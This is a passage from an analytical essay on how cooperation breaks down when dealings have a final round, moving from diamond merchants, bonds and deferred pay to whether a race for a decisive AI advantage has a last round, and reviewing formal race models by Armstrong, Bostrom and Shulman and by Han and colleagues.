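Such a man would often gain financially by stealing. Suppose he earns $50,000 a year, expects to work for ten more years and has a patience of 0.95. His future earnings are then worth about $380,000 to him, while the diamonds he carries may be worth $1 million. The $380,000 overstates what he would lose, because he could still find work outside the trade.

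Richman attributes the brokers' honesty to what they would lose outside business. He uses an economic model of a club, whose members value some goods they can get only by belonging. A broker who fled with the stones would lose his place at prayer, his circle of teachers and the community he grew up in. Religious leaders can punish less serious misconduct by withholding an honour in a ceremony or a place at a sought-after school. A damaged reputation also makes it harder for a man to arrange good marriages for his children. By the time most men start work, they have studied for years and have a wife and children settled in the community, so leaving would be very hard.

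Lee Benham, reviewing Richman's later book for the Independent Institute, recounts a conversation Richman had on 47th Street, the centre of New York's diamond trade. Richman asked a fairly poor man holding millions of dollars' worth of diamonds why he didn't take them and go, and the man replied, "Where would I go?"

The formal model assumes its most important result, that no quantity of diamonds could tempt a person to leave the community, by setting his well-being at zero if he gets none of the community's goods, however rich he is. Real people are more varied, and Richman acknowledges that some do leave for less observant communities or other sects. He also reports that cheating is extremely rare given how much the trade buys and sells on credit, but the trade's secrecy makes that hard to check.

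The success of merchants from India, who entered the world market on a large scale in the 1970s and 1980s, gives his explanation some further support. Many were Palanpuri Jains, a small religious minority from Gujarat that also relied on family firms and close community ties. One dealer complained that his business had stayed small because he had no brother to send to Antwerp. A fuller test would also look for close-knit communities that tried to enter the trade and failed.

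A diamond dealer nearing retirement has reason to stay honest if his heirs can still work in the trade, because cheating would damage the family name. A broker's religious community should restrain him even if the whole trade is about to close, because he will go on living among the same people. Relying on family and community also has drawbacks. Gulati and Weidemaier (2017), in *Commerce Without Law*, a short discussion of Richman's book, note his warnings that insiders can capture such networks and that members can be secretive, hostile to outsiders and unwilling to innovate.

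### How trust among diamond merchants broke down

The arrangements Richman admired did not last in the form he described. In 2008, in *Ethnic Networks, Extra-legal Certainty and Globalisation*, he saw signs that a distribution system that had depended on personal dealings for centuries was weakening. Workers in India polished nine out of ten diamonds, for lower wages than cutters in the West could accept. Antwerp's Jewish merchants were losing business to Indian firms, and Israel's cutting industry was shrinking. He expected further globalisation to put the trade's ethnic networks under severe strain.

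Richman (2017), in *An Autopsy of Cooperation*, reports that trust among the diamond merchants had eroded and that they had lost confidence in their own arbitration. A reader's summary of his book *Stateless Commerce* (2017) attributes this to growing globalisation and the need to do business with strangers. A small proportion of dishonest traders was enough to do damage. De Beers responded by taking control of its diamonds from the mine to the shop, so that it depended less on anyone's reputation.

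A few cheats can do so much harm because profits are thin. Suppose a dealer pays $98 for each $100 of stones he sells on credit. If 2% of his buyers disappear without paying, his profit is gone. He will then ask for cash or charge more, which hurts honest buyers as well. Their good names are now worth less to them, so they have less to lose by cheating, and some who used to pay may stop. Trust can fall a long way like this even if nobody knows when the trade will end.

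Changes in the diamond supply may have added to the problem. De Beers handled close to 100% of the world's uncut diamonds in the 1960s and about 65% by 2006. It shared some of its monopoly profits with the merchants it sold to directly. It had cut their number from about 300 in the early 1980s to 125. Merchants who might lose this privileged position even if they behaved well had less reason to protect it. So De Beers' reorganisation may have been a cause of falling trust as well as a response to it.

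Banks were also pulling back from the trade. Biesheuvel and Wild (2017), in *Diamond Dealers Cling to the Old Days*, describe how representatives of the Dutch bank ABN Amro arrived without notice at Ashit Mehta's offices in Antwerp in December 2012 and locked up $150 million of diamonds. Other family firms were also losing the loans they used to buy stones. A firm that may run out of money next month has a short future, whatever its owners expect for their grandchildren.

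JCK's *New York Diamond Company Sued* quotes David Rosenberg, the president of a Miami diamond exchange, on a series of frauds that each cost dealers several million dollars. He said that people were becoming more reluctant to hand over goods. His impression may be accurate, but he had just warned the trade about a fraud and was probably thinking about frauds more than usual.

The merchants also changed how they handled their largest disputes. According to JCK, Israel's diamond exchange decided that a retired judge would preside over arbitrations of $400,000 or more, hoping that a neutral outsider would restore confidence. A New York lawyer said the Diamond Dealers Club had done well at rebuilding the credibility of its own arbitration. The Israeli exchange evidently no longer thought that merchants alone should judge the biggest cases, but neither step looks like the end of private order.

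When one high-stakes diamond partnership ended, industry custom called for arbitration, but it took a court to make the result final. JCK's *Inside the Leviev–Julius Klein Corporate Divorce* describes two businesses that could not agree on the price at which one would buy out the other. Each side chose an arbitrator, and those two chose a third. One of the first two later resigned, calling the process biased. The arbitrators set a price of $179 million, and the buyers asked a federal court to throw it out. The court confirmed the award, as the lawyer Thaddeus Ewald reports in *Arbitral Award Settling Buyout Price In Diamond Business Dispute Affirmed Over Allegations Of Arbitrator Partiality*.

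The decline of trust among diamond merchants is better evidence about the value of a good reputation than about the effect of a known last round. The trade did not close, and nobody announced that it would. Good reputations became less valuable, and news about bad ones presumably had to travel further. Anyone who looked for trouble only in arrangements with a closing date would have missed this decline.

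### Bonds

Merchants can also protect a final deal by making a cheat lose something other than future business. One way is to require a bond, which is money or property that a member hands over in advance and forfeits if he breaks the rule. In their last season together, each whaling captain could gain 2 by stealing. If each has left a bond of 3 with a harbour master who will give it to the victim of any theft, stealing leaves a captain 1 worse off.

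The bond must also cover the earlier seasons. If it covered only the last one, both captains would be honest in that season regardless of what had happened before, so a captain who stole in the second-to-last season would lose nothing by it.

The bond must also be large enough to allow for the harbour master's mistakes. Suppose he catches 70% of thieves and wrongly takes the bonds of 5% of honest captains. Stealing then raises a captain's chance of losing his bond by 65 percentage points. To outweigh a gain of 2, the bond must be at least 2/0.65, or about 3.1. If the gain were 47, as with the extraordinarily valuable whale, the bond would have to be about 72.

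Few people can afford to post a bond larger than the most they could steal. The diamond brokers carried other people's fortunes because they had none of their own. A bond therefore suits members who are rich relative to what they could steal, and it shuts out poorer members who might be just as honest.

The person who holds the merchants' bonds may also reach a last round. A harbour master holding a hundred bonds of $50,000 could run away with $5 million. One solution is to use a bond that is valuable to the person who posts it but worthless to whoever holds it, such as a broker's standing in his religious community, which its leaders can take away but cannot sell.

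A court can hold bonds and enforce final contracts, but it may weaken the group's own sanctions. In *On the Evolution of Collective Enforcement Institutions*, Masten and Prüfer (2014) find in a theoretical model that communities and courts support different kinds of transactions, and that courts make community enforcement less effective. One possible reason is that courts make it safer for an excluded trader to deal with strangers. If a captain could earn 2 a season instead of 1 after the others shut him out, his good standing would be worth 9 rather than 18 at d = 0.9.

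### Deferred pay

With deferred pay, an employer withholds part of an agent's earnings and pays it only if he leaves with a clean record. Withholding $5,000 a year for twenty years builds up $100,000, ignoring interest. Because this security comes out of his earnings, the agent doesn't need to be rich when he starts.

The fund is largest when it is most needed. In his first year an agent has little money in it, but he has nineteen more years of work to protect. In his last year he has no future work to protect, but the fund can deter a theft of up to about $100,000 if he is sure to be caught, and less if he might get away with it. It won't stop an agent who has a chance to take $1 million.

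The employer is also tempted to cheat, because just before the payment is due he could save $100,000 by falsely accusing the agent. An employer who is closing down has much less to lose from a bad reputation than one who will hire more agents, so agents need an independent trustee or an enforceable contract most when the business is ending. The money must also go into a separate fund, because a bankrupt firm could pay very little of what it promised.

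The money won't deter fraud if the employer pays it too early. If a fraud takes three years to come to light and the agent gets his money on the day he retires, he can cheat in his final year and be gone before anyone notices. The employer would have to hold the money for at least three years after the agent leaves, or be able to recover it later.

### Overlapping generations

A group can outlive all its members if new people keep joining before the old ones leave. Suppose each member belongs for two seasons. In his first, he can give up 1 to help an older member, who gains 3. In his second, the younger members help him only if he did his share when he was young. If a young member values a gain next season at 0.9 times the same gain now, the help he will get later is worth 2.7 to him, so he gives up 1 to earn it. An older member has no chance to defect in his last season because nobody asks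 him to do anything then.

This arrangement depends on good records, because the young must know who helped. It also depends on keeping older members away from serious temptations. A firm loses this protection if it gives a senior partner sole control of its accounts in his final year.

A group's reputation can also keep merchants honest when outsiders cannot keep track of individuals. *Sustaining Group Reputation* describes how societies often rely on group reputation when people trade with strangers they do not expect to meet again. A visitor who will deal with a merchant only once may still trust him, because the merchant's colleagues want other visitors to keep coming. This works only if the colleagues can find out what he did and punish him for cheating. Richman notes that ultra-Orthodox communities punish members who cheat outsiders, because the whole community profits from being trusted.

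An owner without heirs may be able to sell his firm's good name when he retires. This gives him a reason to protect it to the end, but only if the buyer can discover hidden cheating before paying and customers will trust the new owner. Neither condition is certain to hold. A change of control was one of the events that led to end-game disputes in Bernstein's cotton cases, perhaps because the new owners did not feel bound by their predecessors' understandings.

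Above all, an arrangement between overlapping generations needs new recruits. In the two-season example with d = 0.9, a young member helps only if he thinks there is at least a 37% chance that younger people will be there to help him next season. If everybody knows that recruitment will stop on a certain date, the last people to join will get nothing when they are old, so they have no reason to help anyone. Those who joined just before them can foresee this and may stop helping too, as may each earlier group in turn.

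Families share this weakness. Most Nantucket whalers were related through intermarriage, and many later moved to New Bedford. A captain there could care deeply about his sons, but his reputation as a whaler could still be worth less to them every year because fewer of them would go whaling.

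## Whether a race for a decisive AI advantage has a last round

Whaling and the diamond trade declined over decades, so their members had time to notice the decline. An AI race might end much more abruptly. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder "to achieve complete world domination". *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, which quotes this definition, points out that people who favour racing rarely use the term. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, writes of "robust military superiority", which is a weaker claim because a superior army may still face an enemy who can hit back.

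Whether an advantage is decisive also depends on the opposition. *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology capable of conquering the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. A state that can destroy everyone else also lacks a decisive advantage if it would be destroyed in return, because it does not dominate them.

Informal order can fail well short of world domination. Someone whom nobody can stop or punish can break any rule for free, even if he has no wish to rule. A race for that kind of advantage has a true last round if four conditions hold:

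1. Winning ends the others' power to punish the winner.
2. The racers cannot share the prize.
3. The racers believe both of these things.
4. They can tell roughly when the end is near.

If the losers can still punish the winner, the race is an ordinary dispute over very high stakes. If the racers can share the prize, they can offer each other a share in return for restraint. Racers who expect to keep dealing with each other have a reason to behave well, whether or not the race has a last round. They also don't know when to start cheating if they can't see the end coming.

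### How a small lead could grow

AI companies use their models to develop the next ones. If each improvement makes the next one come faster, the leader speeds up before anyone else does. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement.

Suppose a leader takes 12 months to double the capability of its AI, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. A follower goes through the same steps three months later.

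| Months since the leader began | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Leader's as a multiple of follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 18 | 4 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 21 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 22.5 | 16 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| 23.6 | 64 | 7.3 | 8.7 |

The follower is always three months behind, yet the leader ends up almost nine times as capable. If every doubling took 12 months, the leader would stay about 1.2 times as capable throughout. Real progress could not keep speeding up like this, since capability would become infinite after 24 months, and there is no agreed unit of capability. But the example shows that how much a three-month lead matters depends on how fast the technology is improving.

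In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the best-known argument that a short lead could be decisive. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human experts, to do the work of billions of scientists and compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares the result to the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition destroyed Iraq's army, the fourth-largest in the world, in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition, whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, lost 292 people, and Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000.

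Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years could be this decisive, and that even a few months might be enough. A three-year lead fits his comparison well, because if progress is ten times as fast as usual, three years of it equal 30 years at the normal pace. But three months would then equal only two and a half years, and progress would have to be a hundred times as fast as usual for them to equal 25. His claim about the shorter lead therefore depends on a different possibility, that a few months could separate roughly human-level AI from AI that can shut down an enemy's forces by hacking.

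More recent writers make the claim just as strongly. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published an argument that the winner's monopoly would last almost forever and be fatal for the loser. Small Wars Journal (2026) published an article predicting that the winning country will be able to subvert its adversaries and shape the world order. The article describes this happening through cheaper production, economic growth and military spending, a process that would presumably give other countries years to respond.

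### How much AI research AI can do

The best evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development comes from a company in the race. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated how often its coding agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer, finish research work without help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing code to run finished models.

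These are large gains for seven months, but OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI also said humans are still central to AI development.

An earlier report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), shows more clearly what people still do. By August, agents worked 3.1 workdays for every human workday. But people still chose the research priorities and decided which results to pursue, and agents did very little high-level planning. More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI expects the work that is hardest to automate to become the main bottleneck, and expects computing power to limit progress too.

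Bottlenecks can greatly limit the size of the final lead. If AI did 80% of the work on a project instantly and the other 20% took as long as before, the project would go five times as fast. For it to go a hundred times as fast, AI would have to do at least 99% of the work instantly. AI's success rates on separate tasks can therefore rise a lot without bringing anyone close to the speed that would make a three-month lead decisive.

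*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, objects that most tests of AI agents as researchers use narrow tasks with easily checked results. Agents may do well on these and still fail at research where nobody has defined success. The article describes its two case studies as early evidence, and newer models may do better. OpenAI's figures partly answer the objection because they come from real work. But the company's September success rates left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and these may have included much of the open-ended work.

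OpenAI says it has built an automated "research intern" and hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. An AI that could choose research directions well would remove one of the main bottlenecks, though it would still have to wait for computers to run its experiments.

### Followers have stayed close

If self-improvement were already speeding up the leaders' progress more than their competitors', the gap between them should be growing. One way to check is to compare the best closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

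*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) took each major open-weight model's score and looked for the day a publicly available closed model first reached it. Epoch AI, a research group, has made a similar comparison using its own capability index, and its *Open-weight models* includes one for cybersecurity. The British government's AI Security Institute tested hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. *How far behind are open models?* pooled 17 benchmarks, or standard tests, and separated public ones from those whose questions are secret.

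| Comparison | How far open-weight models trailed |
|---|---|
| Raschka, general ability, 3 December 2026 | 93 days for the best Chinese model, 177 for the best American one |
| Epoch AI, general ability, from January 2026 | Four months on average |
| AISI, cybersecurity, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
| Epoch AI, cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on secret ones |

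The lag has not grown steadily. In Raschka's data, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November 2026. But the measured lag depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1, which had the largest gap of the three in Raschka's data. The longer lag on secret tests also suggests that public tests understate the lag, perhaps because developers can prepare for them.

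A leader's closest rivals are often other companies with closed models. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists scores from an independent index in October. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and another Anthropic model each scored 53.

None of this rules out a hidden lead. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. A developer that kept its best model for its own research could pull ahead without changing any of these figures. The difference in capability could also grow while the lag stayed at three months, as the doubling example shows. The figures are good evidence that no developer has yet pulled out of reach with its public models, but much weaker evidence about what would happen once AI did most of the research.

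Followers can stay close because ideas spread. Researchers change jobs and publish papers, and competitors can study a product once it is on sale or steal the technology. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that American companies guarded their secrets so poorly that China could take their methods, or even a finished model, and start its own rapid improvement. Such a theft could suddenly erase the leader's advantage. He wants the companies to tighten their security, which would protect a lead from theft but also make it more likely to become decisive.

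### Turning a better model into power

A leader with a far better model still has to turn that model into something that stops others from punishing the leader. In *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a reading group discussion of Bostrom's book, one participant suggested that the United States had something like a decisive advantage in 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recently survived losing much of its territory and industry, and would probably have responded to losing a few cities by overrunning the rest of Europe.

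The United States never tried it, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The four-year American monopoly on the most destructive weapon yet made did not end dealings between the two countries. This counts somewhat against the idea that a technological lead must bring about a last round, although an atomic bomb could not help design a better one, as an AI system might.

Today's rivals also have nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could overcome these weapons by finding hidden submarines, sabotaging missiles with tiny drones and building thousands of interceptors for each missile that got through. James Fearon disagrees in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from the research organisation RAND. He argues that the attack would be enormously complicated, that nobody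 could rehearse it under real conditions, and that the defender could respond with decoys, random movements and computers cut off from any network.

The attacker needs to be almost perfect. Suppose it has a 99% chance of stopping each of its enemy's 200 warheads. If the chances are independent, it stops all 200 only 13% of the time. With a 99.9% chance for each, it succeeds 82% of the time, but still has nearly a one in five chance of losing at least one city. One overlooked flaw could also let many warheads through at once. A very capable AI might get the odds high enough, but its owner would have to risk millions of lives on an untested calculation.

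Fearon's argument does not apply to every kind of punishment, though. A country can credibly threaten nuclear war to prevent an invasion, but not to punish a rival for breaking an agreement to slow down AI research. To punish smaller offences, the losers would need to control something else the winner could not do without, such as chips or markets. A nuclear-armed loser might therefore survive the race but be unable to enforce the rules the racers had agreed on.

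pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, proposes asking of any supposed route to dominance who could use it, what materials it needs, how long it would take and what could counter it. A plan that depends on millions of drones needs factories, which take time to build and are hard to hide. Hacking needs only computers, so it could happen much faster, but a rival can protect its most important weapons by keeping them off networks.

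In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades. They argue that after a method is invented, people and institutions limit how quickly it is turned into useful products and how quickly organisations adopt them. On this view, rivals would have plenty of time to copy the leader or combine against it. Aschenbrenner argues, by contrast, that robots could build factories without waiting for human organisations to adapt, though he admits that frictions could slow things down. An attacker also needs fewer people to cooperate than a company trying to change how hospitals work, so the pace of economic adoption may be a poor guide to how quickly a military lead could become usable.

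### A winning company still has a government

A company that beats every competitor still has offices and data centres in some country, and its directors can go to prison there. In KatjaGrace's reading group, the AI researcher Paul Christiano thought that an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its assets taken by force than to start taking other people's. He made an exception for a sudden, unexpected jump, in which a company with a tiny share of the world's resources came to hold most of what mattered before anyone could react.

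Aschenbrenner also doubts that a company could win alone. He predicts some form of American government project by 2027 or 2028, because "no startup can handle superintelligence", according to a Stanford Digital Economy Lab summary of his essays (2024). The final stage would then be a contest between states, with no government above them.

A government that can punish a company may choose not to. It has strong reasons to stop the company from defying it, but it may be pleased if the company breaks a promise to a foreign competitor and wins. A company that relies on a rival's restraint therefore needs to know whether both companies answer to the same authority and whether that authority wants the restraint to hold.

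A company can also reach a last round by losing. Like the insolvent cotton merchants who ended up in arbitration, a developer that is about to run out of money has little future business to protect. It therefore has more reason to cheat than the leader, though its competitors might be watching the leader instead.

### Whether the racers could share the prize

Much of what AI might produce, including new medicines and cheaper goods, is easy to share, but only one state can be the strongest. Amodei and Aschenbrenner, two of the best-known people who want democracies to win the race, still expect the winner to share some of the benefits. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* quotes Amodei's proposal to distribute AI's benefits to a growing group of countries in return for their support. Aschenbrenner recalls that the nuclear powers offered other countries help with peaceful nuclear technology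 if they agreed not to build bombs.

Sharing the prize would make cheating less attractive. Suppose two equal racers compete for a prize of 100, and one could raise its chance of winning from 50% to 70% by breaking a safety rule. If the winner takes everything, cheating raises its expected winnings by 20. If the loser is guaranteed 30, the winner gets only 40 more than the loser, and cheating raises its expected winnings by 8.

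It is hard for the loser to be sure of keeping the 30, because a winner who is beyond punishment can take it back despite any promise made before the race. Companies can ask a court to enforce an agreement to share profits, at least while the courts are stronger than the companies. States would need to hand over something valuable before anyone had won. If the losers keep some power to punish the winner, they can also protect their share, so a race that leaves them that power is less likely to be winner-take-all.

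### The dispute over a finish line

A race has a last round only if some event ends it. The usual candidate is AI becoming able to carry on AI research without people, because the leader's progress might then keep accelerating by itself. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* sets out eight possible worlds, based on the answers to three questions. The first is what kind of progress AI will make. If progress leads to superintelligence, even a narrow lead could be decisive. If AI stays "bounded and jagged", with limits to its progress and abilities that vary greatly between fields, it will be important but won't give any country a final victory.

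There may also be several races. The introduction to the collection by Kreps and colleagues cites an article by Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre that identifies five between the United States and China alone. A country could lead in one race and trail in another, and each country would still have something the other wanted.

The lead needed for a decisive advantage can also grow. A technology that would overwhelm today's armies might not overwhelm the armies of 2030 if everyone has better AI by then. The leader has to get far enough ahead of rivals who are also improving, and then stay there. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its "research intern" goal, and by December its competitors were still releasing models of similar quality. That milestone did not end the race, though a system able to do a researcher's whole job would be a much better test of whether a milestone can.

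People who disagree about whether the race has a last round often agree that a small lead would be decisive if AI could improve itself very fast without running into limits. They disagree about how likely such rapid improvement is, and the evidence from OpenAI so far fits either a coming acceleration or a series of bottlenecks.

### When people wrongly believe in a last round

Racers act on what they expect, so believing in a last round can do damage even if there isn't one. Two whaling captains who wrongly think this is their final season will both steal, and they will no longer trust each other when they meet again next year.

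A captain may steal without being certain that dealings are about to end. At d = 0.9, future dealings are worth 18 to him if he knows they will continue. If he thinks there is a one in three chance that they are about to end, they are worth 12, and any temptation larger than 12 makes him steal. He may also steal if he doesn't fear the end but suspects that the other captain does.

States might not only break an agreement but start a war, which would be hard to undo if they had wrongly expected a last round. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that a government could attack a rival's AI programme because it feared a disarming first strike, even if such a strike was technically impossible. Miles Brundage warns that a state might feel it had to strike first if it thought its nuclear deterrent was about to become useless.

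The Lowy Institute piece describes an extreme form of this reasoning, claiming that Washington and Beijing both know the technology is unsafe but race anyway because each fears the other's victory more. This would be rational only for a government that thought losing was nearly as bad as a catastrophe for everyone, or thought its own restraint would do little to prevent one. The results of formal models of the race depend heavily on such assumptions.

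Some military writers seem to believe in a final contest. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, urges the "Free World" to win the AGI race and calls for a philosophy of war suited to the end of the world as we know it. But we can learn little from published articles about what presidents and company directors think, and authors can have their own reasons for drama. Aschenbrenner, for example, founded an investment firm focused on AGI. In September 2026, however, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Such a call makes more sense from someone who thinks competitors can still strike a bargain.

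### Whether anyone can see the end coming

Brundage forecast in 2025 that AI would be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027, and OpenAI has its target of March 2028. Both dates concern what AI will be able to do, and a decisive advantage might come years later or never. Racers could still organise their expectations around such dates, much as players in Duffy's experiment tried to guess when a random match would stop.

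The leader will probably know more than anyone else. In a LessWrong discussion of *Research acceleration*, an OpenAI employee commented that self-improvement could become the most important source of progress in the next few years and that, by default, outsiders would see little of it. A leader might then realise that the last round had begun while its competitors, thinking they had years left, kept following the rules and missed their last chance to respond.

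OpenAI has proposed that all leading developers publish measures of how far AI is speeding up their research. Sarah Kreps gives a reason to welcome this. She thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when states are unsure what their rivals can do and may miscalculate. She thinks a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous because it pushes companies to cut corners.

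The theory of last rounds complicates the case for transparency. Published figures remove a reason for panic if they show that nobody is close to winning. But if they show that one developer will win in about six months, everyone learns at the same time that the end is near and, by backward induction, each has a reason to defect now. Openness is therefore safer if it starts early, while the racers still have time to agree on what they will do if somebody pulls ahead.

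### What to look for

A failed attempt to punish a winner would be the clearest proof that it was beyond punishment, but that proof would come too late to help anyone. The observations below could be made earlier.

| Condition | Observations that support it | Observations that count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning ends the others' power to punish | Whole research projects become many times faster, including the choice of what to study. The leader's advantage on secret tests widens over several releases. The leader stops needing its rivals' chips, money and markets. | Followers keep catching up within months. Projects still wait for people or computers. Missile submarines remain hard to find. A government orders a leading developer to stop, and it does. |
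| The racers cannot share the prize | Customers quickly abandon every developer except the leader. States turn down reliable offers of a share. | Several developers make good money from similar models. Racers give one another shares or access that they cannot easily take back. |
| The racers believe both of these things | Their private plans leave out any dealings with rivals after a certain date. States prepare attacks on data centres. | They sign long contracts that pay off only if their rivals are still in business. |
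| They can tell roughly when the end is near | Insiders at competing developers privately expect it at about the same time, and their estimates stop moving. | Forecast dates keep slipping, or insiders differ by many years. |

Some of AI developers' behavior is easy to misread. Companies also spend heavily and rush out products in ordinary markets, so fast releases do not show that anyone expects a final victory. A developer that stops publishing its research may be hiding a breakthrough or a disappointment. A follower that matches the leader's public model may have matched one that the leader's own researchers stopped using months ago, so an outside inspector would learn more from the model they use now.

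## What formal models of the race say about restraint

A developer or state that could win a decisive advantage by cheating might still prefer to hold back. The attempt could fail and leave it without partners, or it could succeed but produce an AI that nobody can control. Several researchers have built formal models that weigh these outcomes. Nobody knows the right numbers to put into the models, so they can't predict what the racers will do, but they help show what restraint would depend on.

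### A decisive prize in the captains' game

With the usual payoffs of 5, 3 and 1 and d = 0.9, two whaling captains who stay honest for good each get 3 a season. Counting the present season, that is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. Now suppose a captain who steals also has a chance p of winning a prize W next season, which replaces all his later whaling. If he doesn't win it, the other captain never trusts him again and he gets 1 a season, which is worth 10 from next season on. Cheating pays if

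5 + 0.9 × [pW + (1 − p) × 10] > 30

This simplifies to p(W − 10) > 17.8. If the captain has a one-in-ten chance of winning, the prize must be worth more than 188 to tempt him, which is over six times the value of lasting restraint. If he has an even chance, a prize above 46 is enough.

A hurried win may be worthless, for example if a developer skipped its safety tests. If there is a 30% chance of this, a captain with an even chance of winning needs a prize above 65, instead of 46, to make hurrying worthwhile. If he also loses 100 when the win is worthless, he needs a prize of about 108.

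The example leaves out what may be the strongest reason to cheat in a race, which is fear that the rival will cheat first. Suppose W is 40 and a captain who cheats alone has an even chance of winning. If a captain trusts his partner, he stays honest, because honesty is worth 30 to him and cheating 27.5. But if the partner cheats this season, an honest captain gets nothing now and has a 50% chance of getting nothing ever again, because the partner may win. His prospects are worth 4.5. If he cheats too, and each captain has a one in four chance of winning, his prospects are worth 14.5. He should therefore stay honest only if he thinks his partner is less than 20% likely to cheat this season.

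### A race that the teams run once

A lot of later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended, and if it doesn't, there is a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

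Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety slightly gains a little chance of winning, which matters more to it the greater its enmity, e. But it also makes disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway, which are one in n when there are n teams. Each team therefore chooses the safety level at which the gain and loss balance, μ/(en), or full safety if that figure is above 1. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, safety is one half and the chance of disaster is 50%.

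The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 1, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In this model, knowledge makes the race more dangerous because a team takes more risks when it knows that its own capability is low, or that it leads with a rival close behind. Lower enmity between teams always reduces the danger.

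The teams in the model race only once, so nobody can punish a team that cut corners or reward one that didn't. Because every race is a last round, we can't use the model to learn whether the prospect of later dealings would keep the teams careful. The model also excludes teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

### Near and distant prizes

*Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which developers can respond to one another along the way. Each step towards winning brings a small benefit, and the last also brings a large prize. Safe developers pay a cost at every step. Unsafe ones avoid the cost and move faster, but risk a disaster. A third type starts out safe and then copies whatever its rival did in the previous step. Over time, developers imitate the types that do well.

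In one set of examples, the prize is worth 10,000 and each step brings 4. If the race takes 100 steps, the prize averages 100 per step and far outweighs everything else. Unsafe developers, who move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, then make up 81% of the population in the long run, even with a 75% chance of disaster. If the race takes a million steps, the prize averages only 0.01 per step. Han and colleagues give two examples of this kind, in which the unsafe share is 13% and 20%.

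Retaliation works only in a long race. In a short one, a developer that starts out safe and then copies its rival falls behind in the first step, and the unsafe rival stays ahead and wins the prize.

The short race also has a range of risks in which everyone would be better off if all developers were safe, but competition still favours unsafe ones. If unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, they earn more as a group when their chance of disaster is below 33%. Above 33%, a population of safe developers earns more, but safety spreads only if the chance is above 78%. If a developer is equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival, a safe developer averages a quarter of the prize, because it gets half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer averages three quarters, because it gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe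 one. It also gets the prize 1.5 times as fast, so only a very high chance of disaster cancels its advantage.

Han and colleagues conclude that announcing AGI's imminent arrival could itself make developers less careful. This fits what happens in the captains' game as the end gets closer, but the effect depends on developers believing the announcement.

In a preliminary draft, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) object that the model lets a kind of natural selection weed out unsafe developers. In reality, one developer's failure can harm all the others, and a global catastrophe would leave no competitors to learn from the mistake. They also criticise Armstrong and colleagues, among others, for giving the race a known endpoint. Real competitors don't know when the race will end, and their choices affect the date. A model with a known endpoint can't test whether the threat of renewed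 racing would sustain an agreement.

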